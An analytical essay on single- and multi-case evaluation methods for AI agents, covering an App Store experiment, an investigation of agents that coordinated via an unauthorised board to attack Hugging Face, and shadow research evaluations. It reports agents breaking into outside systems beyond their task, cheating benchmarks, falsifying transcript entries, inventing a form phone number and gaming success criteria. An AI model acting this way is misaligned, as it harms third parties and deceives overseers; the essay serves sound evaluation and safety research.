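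How much else the case shows depends on what the agent did. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have visible formatting errors. So the agent can get an app published, but this run doesn't show that it can make a good one. The case also turned out easier than it might have been, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections. Kapoor and colleagues therefore never saw how the agent would handle a rejection, which they consider a plausible point of failure. As in Aalborg, the researchers could not know how hard their case was until they were well into it.

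Other single-case evaluations have caused arguments because nobody had defined the achievement in advance. The C compiler that Claude agents wrote could compile Linux, but it produced less efficient code than GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts thought the agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics thought the compiler was far below professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend stating beforehand which capability an evaluation measures and what would follow from success.

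### Why did the agent invent a phone number?

The phone number the agent invented for Apple's form was reserved for fiction. The agent asked for help with the credentials but not for a real number. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have been partly responsible, because they had told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. Another possible explanation is that the agent fills gaps in forms with plausible text regardless of its instructions.

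*Process tracing* is the usual method for choosing between such explanations within one case. The researcher reconstructs the sequence of events and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

Failing a *hoop test* rules out an explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. If the instructions caused the invention, the agent must have received them before it reached the form. It did, because they were part of the set-up, so this explanation remains possible. The rival explanation remains possible too, because the agent would have had the same instructions either way.

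According to BetterEvaluation, a resource site for evaluators, passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation without definitively ruling out the alternatives, while failing one weakens the explanation without eliminating it. Here, the smoking gun would be a passage in the agent's logged reasoning where it considers asking for a phone number but decides not to because requests count against it.

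Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a researcher starts out 30% confident that the instructions were to blame. They think the log would contain such a passage with probability 0.60 if this is true and 0.05 if it is false. If they find the passage, their confidence should become

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

If they search the log and don't find such a passage, the same rule gives a probability of 0.12 / 0.785, or about 0.15. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, 12 to 1, and especially on the smaller one. Agents' written reasoning is not always a reliable record of what drove their behaviour. If an agent might write such a passage 20% of the time even when the instructions made no difference, the probability after finding one falls from 0.84 to 0.56.

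A second, independent clue of the original strength would raise 0.84 to about 0.98. Another passage repeating the same thought would add very little. Methodologists call evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the others a *doubly definitive* test, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have such evidence.

Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) point out that a single case would be enough to establish a cause if one could observe what would have happened without that cause. Historians can't rerun a revolution, but AI researchers with the right access can restart an agent from a saved point and change one thing, as UK AISI did when it edited the summaries of Mythos 5's worst run. For the phone number, a researcher could return the agent to Apple's form without the warning about requests for help. Because the agent's choices vary between runs, the researcher would need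 a few dozen restarts under each condition. They would also have to simulate whatever had changed outside the agent, such as Apple's website.

Even a complete explanation of one case is weak evidence about other cases. In the Integrated Inferences example, the researcher initially thinks the background condition is equally likely to be present in one third or two thirds of the population. They then study a case where both the cause and the outcome were present, the most useful kind of case in this example. Finding the condition there settles what happened in that case but raises their confidence in the two-thirds share only from 50% to 62%.

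### How often would it happen again?

When an agent succeeds in its only trial, the standard exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate at which a success would have a 2.5% chance, and in a single trial that chance is the rate itself. The App Store result is therefore compatible with an agent that nearly always succeeds and with one that fails 39 times out of 40.

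A few more trials help a lot. If all of them succeed, the lower end rises to 29% after three and 69% after ten.

Failures work similarly. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | The success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
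| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Beyond about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. The same formula applies to accidents. If a firm's agent has done 30 tasks without deleting anything, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the deletion rate is no higher than 9.5% per task.

A single success proves that an agent can do a task, but a single failure doesn't prove that it can't, because one failure is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. The agent may have been unlucky, had a poor scaffold, or been blocked by a CAPTCHA.

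These bounds also assume that the trials are independent draws from the population of interest. Ten more attempts at the breathing app with the same set-up would narrow the interval for that app and set-up, but they would provide very little evidence about games, banking apps or other models.

### Three objections to single-case evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues expect critics to call evaluations like theirs unscientific, and they accept many of the criticisms. The most serious one for readers of a published success is that failures may go unpublished. Suppose 20 teams each try a task that agents complete 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and that team may be the only one to publish. The 2.5% lower limit holds only if readers would have heard about the result either way. If they know only that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, the limit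 falls to about 0.13%.

Unreported failures don't undermine the claim that the task is possible, since one real success is enough to establish it. Some failures also get published. The survey by Kapoor and colleagues includes an agent that ran a shop at a loss and another that was stuck in one part of a Pokémon game for about 80 hours. But they acknowledge that the write-ups often come only from the people who ran the experiment, with little independent checking, and a developer can choose which of its own runs to describe. Their recommendations to report costs and interventions and to release logs help readers interpret published attempts. Announcing each attempt before it starts would address selective reporting more directly, because outsiders could then count the unsuccessful attempts.

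Critics can also say that a best-case demonstration is unrepresentative by design. Kapoor and colleagues reply that this is the purpose. They want to know the most an agent can achieve with ample resources and some human help, because what is possible only under good conditions today may soon be common. They call this measuring an upper bound, but a single success shows only that the best agents can do at least this much, and they may be able to do a good deal more.

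Even a single success is hard to interpret when a human helped. In another surveyed experiment, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both gamed the success criterion when working alone, and Claude Code succeeded only with human guidance. Reporting only the success would have given Claude Code credit for some of the human's work.

A best case can't show how soon the ability will become common. In the App Store case, the argument for an early warning rests mainly on how little time and money the task took. Building and submitting the app took 45 minutes and $25, and a spammer would pay the set-up cost only once. Those figures are a good reason to expect imitators. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

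The remaining objection is that nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because Apple's rules and reviewers change and later agents may find the published account online and learn from it. Kapoor and colleagues have released their full logs, so others can check their interpretation and look for things they missed. This checking matters most for claims about how the agent behaved, since the researchers warn that their search of the logs was incomplete. The claim that an agent can publish an app needs less support because the app is in the store.

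Claims about frequency need more runs, and released logs can't substitute for them. Repeating the same task would give a better estimate for that task, while trying a different task would test whether the finding generalizes. The group's later study of AI research used two cases instead of one. If another team tried to publish a new app in the App Store and failed, though, they would have to work out whether the first success had been lucky, the new app was harder, or Apple had become stricter.

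## One incident with many agents: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and had meant them to work in isolation. It asked two outside organisations, the nonprofit AI tester METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, to assess "one part of the incident" (Fortune, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes both the attack and the limits of their evidence.

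In Yin's terms, this is an embedded single-case design. The case is one attack, and the units within it are agents and messages. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board.

Even the size of the board depends on whether a researcher counts entries or items. OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries, but about 87% of them are pieces of files that agents had split up. Whole files make up about 8% of the 70,000 items. A researcher who counted entries would conclude that the agents mostly shared files, when they mostly wrote to each other.

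### Where the case begins and ends

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems for the first time that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The end date has some independent support, since Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with that.

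Nearly all the data come from 7 July or later, so the start date is less meaningful than it looks. OpenAI says it erased the agents' earlier messages on 6 July when it replaced the system they were using. The only transcript the investigators saw from before then shows an agent discovering a message board that other agents had already set up. OpenAI has also said that agents used unauthorised boards in training from May onwards and compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope.

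These boundaries work well for a case study of cooperating agents attacking an outside company, but badly for one of how agents begin to cooperate without permission, because the agents were already doing so before the data start.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself contributed to the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that it did. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

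That is a plausible finding, but the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, but the investigators could not follow this up. The report therefore supports the conclusion that the benchmark played a part, but cannot establish whether training played a larger one.

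### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then, at the investigators' request, about 200 more. OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Because this search selected on the outcome, it produced plenty of material on how the attack unfolded but little on agents that stayed out of it. Nobody knew how many attackers the search had missed.

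To find out, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during their second visit and had an AI agent look for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agent found the authors of three. OpenAI searched more carefully for the authors of the same 15 and found six, then did the same for about 300 attack-related messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

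On 3 August, the investigators proposed using a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take much longer. In their draft of 7 August, the investigators warned that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this with its own check and invited them back.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a text search for contact with the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Of these, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The new rule is better because it selects transcripts regardless of whether the agent attacked anyone. However, the final 1,300 still include transcripts chosen under the old rule. About 180 of those were also selected under the new rule, but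 roughly 100 are there only because they showed signs of intrusion.

The investigators then repeated the check with 100 randomly chosen messages on any subject. The intervals below are standard exact intervals, except the one for OpenAI's larger check, which is approximate.

| Check | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, attack-related messages | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
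| The same messages, OpenAI's search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger check | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| 1,300 transcripts, at least the author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

In most of the six cases where the AI agent found the author but not the action, the message was written after the transcript broke off or during a stretch that a system reset had erased. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The result of 99 out of 100 does not quite support the first figure by itself, since its lower limit is 94.6%.

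The check measures coverage of messages rather than agents. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear as an agent that posted one, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all. Any missing agents therefore probably posted little or nothing. The text search should have caught most of the agents that only read the board, so this probably matters little for the account of the attack. It would matter more for a study of agents that saw the board and decided not to take part.

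### Who joined, and who had the chance

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, so the data allow a comparison between joiners and non-joiners. But comparing all 700 joiners with all 500 others would mostly show which agents were running at the right time, because many of the others may never have had the chance to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. At most 53 of them stayed out, so about 450 of the 500 non-joiners must come from outside this group. Many of those may have stopped running before the attack or arrived when it was nearly over.

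The better comparison is within the 533. Fifty-odd transcripts are few enough for people to read closely, at least around the moment of decision. One agent on the board refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. It is a deviant case in Seawright and Gerring's scheme, and the natural next step would be to compare it with an agent that had the same model and a similar task but joined.

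The published analysis of motives covers only agents that joined, so it can't explain why they joined when others didn't. An AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons they gave, often several for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the benchmark's automatic scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. But if 50 of the 53 agents that stayed out also wanted to learn about the scorer, that motive wouldn't distinguish the two groups. The agents also read and answered one another's messages, so the 700 joiners made far fewer than 700 independent decisions.

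The report estimates that about 5% of the attackers, or some 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That would mean roughly 29% of the 122 Sol agents that had contact with the board were attackers, compared with 62% of the 1,074 HPIM agents. But Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title, gives the 5% as Sol's share of the activity, in which case this calculation doesn't hold. Differences in when the two groups ran could also explain the gap.

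The sample can't show why some agents reached the board. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, so the 1,200 are at most about 6% of them. The text search left out the rest. Wijk and colleagues say the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. To test whether impossible tasks led agents to the board, one would need to know how common such tasks were among agents that never found it.

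A first answer would require only counts of agents, not more transcripts. Suppose 80% of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, compared with 35% of all the agents OpenAI started. Agents with impossible tasks would then have reached the board about seven times as often as the others. The same arithmetic would show whether agents running on HPIM were more likely to reach the board than those running on Sol, but it requires the number of agents started on each model, and OpenAI withheld some of the figures on the scale of the experiments.

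Some findings also rest on far fewer than 1,300 transcripts. To check whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task, the investigators ran AI classifiers on between 10 and 30 transcripts from the early set of 285. They found many agents that understood this and none that thought the attack was part of the task. Even with 30 transcripts, the true share of agents that thought so could be nearly 10%. The investigators also searched every transcript for agents that thought of alerting a human, and found three to six that considered it and none that did. The main uncertainty in that result is whether the AI classifier missed any.

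### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted developers to log incidents systematically and to give independent researchers deep access in the most serious cases.

| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
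|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to HPIM, on which about 95% of the attackers ran |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI retrieved; no direct access to its systems |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Classifiers over the training data, and ideally retraining without parts of it | Training out of scope |
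| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site; four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR had also said that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts more quickly, and this one is best seen as an investigation of that kind. It came fairly close to the proposal on transcripts and interviews. OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders seldom see, and raised their limit for AI-assisted reading tenfold over the three visits.

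The most damaging gap is that the investigators had no access to the model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This rules out the kind of replay experiment that UK AISI ran on Mythos 5. One agent justified continuing the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", and the investigators have only the agent's own account of its reasons. With access to the model, they could have removed the peers' messages from its context and seen whether it still attacked, then done the same with the impossible task.

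The agreement also left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR already had material on the first question, having documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions at several developers, according to The Decoder. Answering the other two would probably have required access to HPIM or its training data.

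OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the rest are paraphrased or omitted. As a safeguard, the public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. Readers can therefore learn whether the investigators objected to the cuts, but not what was cut.

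### Losing sight of the incident

Yin's warning about getting absorbed in the smaller units applies unusually well to this investigation. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens each, far more than three people can read in six days. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that understanding what was happening would have been impossible without AI tools, "especially in aggregate".

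The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to absorb it all. They ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, and say they could not read or use much of the output from several. The readers also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so they could make a plainly deceptive act sound harmless.

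GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no specific lie. Ordinary unreliability seems the more pressing problem, because it is known to have affected the results. For instance, the share of agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts was 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, though all the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

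The investigators' best safeguard against losing sight of the whole incident was a timeline of the attack. To build it, they matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them and estimated when each action took place. They checked 20 of these estimates against exact times from OpenAI, and the estimates were within a few minutes. A larger test on about 139,000 actions gave a median error of 12 seconds, but it mainly covered stretches where known times were close together. Elsewhere, a few estimates may be hours off. The order of the main events is therefore probably right, but claims that one agent had an idea minutes before another are less certain.

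The whole incident is also hard to see because the agreed scope covered only the agents. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The company opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. According to Fortune, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. The decision to restart and the slow detection may be the most important parts of the case for preventing a repeat, but agent transcripts cannot explain them because they concern the developer. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The investigators were also not asked to check OpenAI's own report, and they did not see it before publication.

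### How independent was it?

Critics object that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and the reading tools, and could cut non-public material from the text. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Some critics add that OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny while accepting little of it, and that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun coordinating before the period open to investigation. *AI:AM Highlights*, a podcast digest from The Cognitive Revolution, discusses the investigation under the heading "Scoped to fail".

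The investigators concede part of this. They took no payment apart from the credits, but they write that METR depends on good working relationships with developers and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and consider the exercise an excellent precedent, because OpenAI opened a live investigation to them and repeatedly supplied more data when they asked.

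The investigators' admission probably affects the report's emphasis and tone more than its counts. The clearest evidence of their independence is that they told OpenAI its first selection of transcripts was inadequate, quantified the problem, and got a better set as a result. Critics say they should have withdrawn, but withdrawing seems worse than the problem, because the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The critics' complaint about verification is harder to answer. The full logs of the App Store experiment are public, whereas readers of the Hugging Face report have 30 verbatim passages of reasoning from over a thousand very long transcripts. For the rest, they have to trust the investigators, who relied on an AI model for much of the reading.

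## What comparing several cases adds

Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks in OpenAI's benchmark contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't rerun the attack to check. A researcher could also test their conclusion against a second case. How much that case helps depends on why the researcher chose it and whether they stated beforehand what they expected to find.

### Replication and sampling

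A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters follows *sampling logic*. The voters represent an electorate, no single voter matters much, and interviewing more of them gives a more precise percentage. *Replication logic*, which Yin adapted from laboratory science, treats each case as a separate experiment. The researcher chooses a case for which a theory makes a prediction and checks whether the prediction holds. *Building Theories from Case Study Research* (Eisenhardt, 1989) explains that researchers using replication logic check a hypothesis against each case individually, rather than using summary statistics to test it on all the cases together, as in sampling logic.

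Yin distinguishes a *literal replication*, where the theory predicts the same result as before, from a *theoretical replication*, where it predicts a different result for a reason stated in advance. Evaluators could test the explanation of the Hugging Face attack with a literal replication on another hacking benchmark with many impossible tasks, where agents should again look for ways to cheat. A theoretical replication could use a benchmark with no impossible tasks, where agents should cheat much less because they have a legitimate way to finish.

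The contrasting case often provides much more information than another literal replication. Suppose a rival theory is that training made these agents prone to cheat at everything. On a benchmark with impossible tasks, the chance of cheating might be 90% under the impossible-task theory and 80% under the rival (all the percentages here are invented). Each literal replication that turns out as predicted would then favour the impossible-task theory by only 1.125 to 1 (0.90/0.80). On a benchmark without impossible tasks, the chance of no cheating might be 90% under the impossible-task theory but only 20% under the rival. A single result without cheating would then favour the impossible-task theory by 4.5 to 1, which is more than twelve independent literal replications would together (1.125¹² ≈ 4.1).

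Yin suggests that a study of six to ten cases might include two or three literal replications and four to six theoretical ones. The approach fails when a prediction, such as "agents under pressure sometimes cheat", is so loose that any result would fit it. It also can't measure frequency. Even if a theory correctly predicts the results on six hand-picked benchmarks, we don't know how common cheating is on benchmarks in general.

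### Eisenhardt's method

Eisenhardt, a management scholar at Stanford, wrote her 1989 paper as a guide to building a new theory from several cases. The researcher starts with a question and, as far as possible, no hypothesis. They choose cases that are likely to extend the theory or fill a gap in it, collect several kinds of data, and write up each case separately before comparing any. Then they look for patterns, for example by listing the similarities and differences between each pair of cases. They check each tentative hypothesis against every case and revise it when a case doesn't fit. They stop adding cases when they learn very little from new ones, a point known as *theoretical saturation*.

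Eisenhardt and Jay Bourgeois's study of eight microcomputer firms shows why a case that doesn't fit a theory can be useful. They had proposed that political coalitions among executives have stable memberships, but one firm contradicted this. In a survey, they might have dismissed that firm as noise. Here, they found that its executive team was newly formed, and another case showed the same pattern. They revised the theory to say that coalitions become more stable over time.

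Harris and Sutton, whom Eisenhardt cites, studied eight dying organisations, two in each of four categories. A researcher could use the same design to study why coding agents delete live data, choosing two firms for each combination of backups (separate or on the same volume) and agent access (broad or restricted). The researcher could then see whether a pattern repeats between similar firms before comparing different ones.

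Eisenhardt wrote that four to ten cases usually work well. With fewer than four, it is hard to develop a theory of any complexity, and the evidence is likely to be unconvincing unless the case contains several smaller ones. With more than ten, researchers struggle with the volume of data. Many readers took this range as a rule, but Eisenhardt (2021), in *What is the Eisenhardt Method, really?*, says the method doesn't require a particular number and cites good studies with two to 29 cases. One study of eight start-up accelerators also covered 37 ventures inside them.

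The method is risky when researchers use the same cases to build a theory and to test it. Eisenhardt acknowledges that theories built this way often fit their cases surprisingly well, and explains that the analysis aims for fit. Researchers refine their concepts until a common pattern appears, and making a concept more abstract can change how many cases display it. This is a legitimate way to invent a theory, but it makes a good fit weak evidence that the theory is true. Testing the theory requires new cases and fixed definitions of its concepts.

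### Mill's methods and matched cases

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the basic logic of comparing cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). Under his *method of agreement*, a researcher who finds that several instances of a phenomenon share only one circumstance infers that this circumstance is causally connected to the phenomenon. For example, the deletions at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club involved different products and companies, but in all three the agent could delete live data.

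That similarity is not very helpful, since an agent without such access couldn't have deleted anything, and many agents with it presumably never do. The method also fails when an outcome has several possible causes. If one agent deleted a database because of a vague instruction and another because of a badly scoped access token, the method would wrongly discard both causes because neither is common to both cases.

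Mill's *method of difference* compares an instance where the phenomenon occurs with one where it doesn't, when the two differ in only one circumstance. UK AISI came close to this when it replayed Mythos 5 with and without an explicit instruction not to attack.

Real-world incidents almost never differ in just one respect. Mill doubted that his methods could establish causes in politics, where many causes act together. Even in a controlled replay, one run with the instruction and one without aren't enough, because agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent attacks half the time whether or not it has the instruction, then in a quarter of such pairs it will attack only in the run without the instruction, and the instruction will appear to have worked.

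*Most-similar* and *most-different* designs apply the same logic to cases that researchers find rather than create. In a most-similar design, the cases have similar backgrounds but differ in the suspected cause. Suppose two teams at one company use the same coding agent and cloud host, but only one team requires confirmation before a deletion. If only the team without the confirmation prompt loses data, the prompt is a good candidate explanation. The design fails if the team with the prompt is also more careful in other ways, which seems likely.

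Eisenhardt describes a related design called *polar types*, in which researchers choose extreme cases that are otherwise similar. She and a colleague compared high- and low-performing collaborations within each of six software firms, so that differences between firms couldn't explain the gap in performance. Researchers using this design compare how the good and bad cases unfolded and try to find out what separated them, without starting from a suspected cause.

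In a most-different design, the cases share little except the suspected cause and the outcome. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems in three contrasting fields: educational assessment, healthcare decision support and financial distress prediction. They tested a way to give an AI system the rules of its field, including laws, an organisation's procedures and professional norms. Across the cases, they observed that human experts could change only the organisation's own rules.

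A pattern found in settings as different as schools and hospitals is unlikely to be peculiar to either. But the cases shared a research team and a design approach, and either could have influenced the pattern. A most-different design fails when cases that look unrelated share an unnoticed cause. AI products that look unrelated often share one because they run on the same model.

### One rich story or several comparable cases

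In 1991, the management scholars Gibb Dyer and Alan Wilkins argued that Eisenhardt's method sacrifices context, because researchers who compare several cases reduce each to a few *constructs*, or measurable concepts, and lose the story of how events unfolded. They thought a deep account of one setting was more likely to produce good theory. One of their examples was William Foote Whyte's *Street Corner Society*, a study of an Italian-American neighbourhood in Boston.

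Eisenhardt replied the same year that good theory needs both better stories and better constructs. She later attributed the trade-off between rich description and theoretical development to journals' page limits. These limits matter less for AI research, where teams can publish full logs online. Whyte's book also supports Eisenhardt's argument, since much of it contrasts a street-corner gang with a club of ambitious college men.

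The App Store experiment gives some support to Dyer and Wilkins, because a table comparing ten attempts might have left out the invented phone number. But one detailed account can't show whether the number mattered to Apple's decision. Detailed description seems better for noticing a problem than for explaining it, which usually requires a comparison. *Theory building from cases* (2007), a later article by Eisenhardt and Melissa Graebner, describes the method as using "one or more cases", so Eisenhardt was not ruling out single cases.

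The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba took a more statistical position in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). They advised researchers to collect data on as many observable implications of a theory as possible. This needn't mean studying more cases, because one case can contain observations of many people at many times. They worried that a single observation might be a mistake or a fluke, and that it can't separate the effects of several possible causes. They also warned against studying only cases in which the outcome occurred, which is a problem with a collection of database deletions.

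Their critics object that evidence from within a case is not a small sample. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz compare the researcher to a detective, who may solve a murder with a single smoking gun even when there are few other clues. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett add that including more cases has drawbacks, because researchers may stretch a concept until it covers things that aren't alike.

The critics are right about explanations of a single event. If an agent issues 400 harmless commands and then deletes a database, one line in the log might explain the deletion, but counting the harmless commands won't. But King, Keohane and Verba's worry about flukes is still serious for AI agents, because their behaviour is partly random.

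### Two unpublished papers, two rejections

In their next study after the App Store experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two cases to examine whether agents can do research when there is no fixed score to improve. Benchmarks can't easily measure this, because software has to grade the answers. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but they can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. The reviews are also inconsistent. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

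Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In "Personas", researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere asked whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "TabPFN", which involved researchers at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

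Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model fees, extra credit for renting computing hardware, and full web access. It could get feedback from a sub-agent acting as a conference reviewer and from three outside AI review tools. The agents had six days, including a 24-hour extension that the researchers granted because both agents had stopped with drafts that their own reviewer still rated below acceptance. The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked both agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable.

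The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

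The problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

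The AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS rejects papers longer than nine pages without reviewing them.

### How much two rejections show

Kirgis and colleagues count five runs: two main runs, two earlier pilots on the same questions with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and a later check run with a different model. They judged the pilot papers too poor to send to the original authors and report no author score for the check run, so only the two main runs have expert grades.

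If the two main runs were independent draws from a population of similar research questions, the success rate could still be as high as 78%, by the formula for failures given earlier. The scores also do little to distinguish between reasonable forecasts. Before the experiments, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Two independent failures would occur 49% of the time if the true rate for each paper were 30%, and 81% of the time if it were 10%, so the rejections favour 10% over 30% by less than two to one. They count strongly against only the most optimistic forecast, which was 95%.

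The forecasts about how the agents would behave are more informative. Seven of the twelve collaborators expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Both predictions match what the team found. But the collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering and honesty. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which didn't happen, and seven expected selective reporting, of which the team found no significant evidence. Yin would ask for predictions derived from a theory, and these were closer to educated guesses, but at least the team recorded them in advance.

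The stronger evidence is that the same process occurred in both main runs. Each agent began with ambitious ideas, tested them on weak data, abandoned them early, and then defended a narrow negative result. The team had seen agents commit too early in the pilots, so it added a rule against starting to write before 48 hours of exploration, but the main agents still committed too early. A pattern that persists after researchers try to prevent it is better evidence than one they only notice twice, although this rule was weak because a sub-agent could waive it.

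The study's two cases provide literal replication but no theoretical replication. If agents lack research judgement, they should fail at both questions, and they did. Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with the group's earlier success in the App Store, but that experiment used an older model on a much shorter task with a different measure of success. A closer contrast would use the same two papers. The researchers could give a new agent each paper's hypothesis and choice of datasets, ask it to do the rest, and have the same people grade its work. If poor judgement is the main problem, this agent should do much better.

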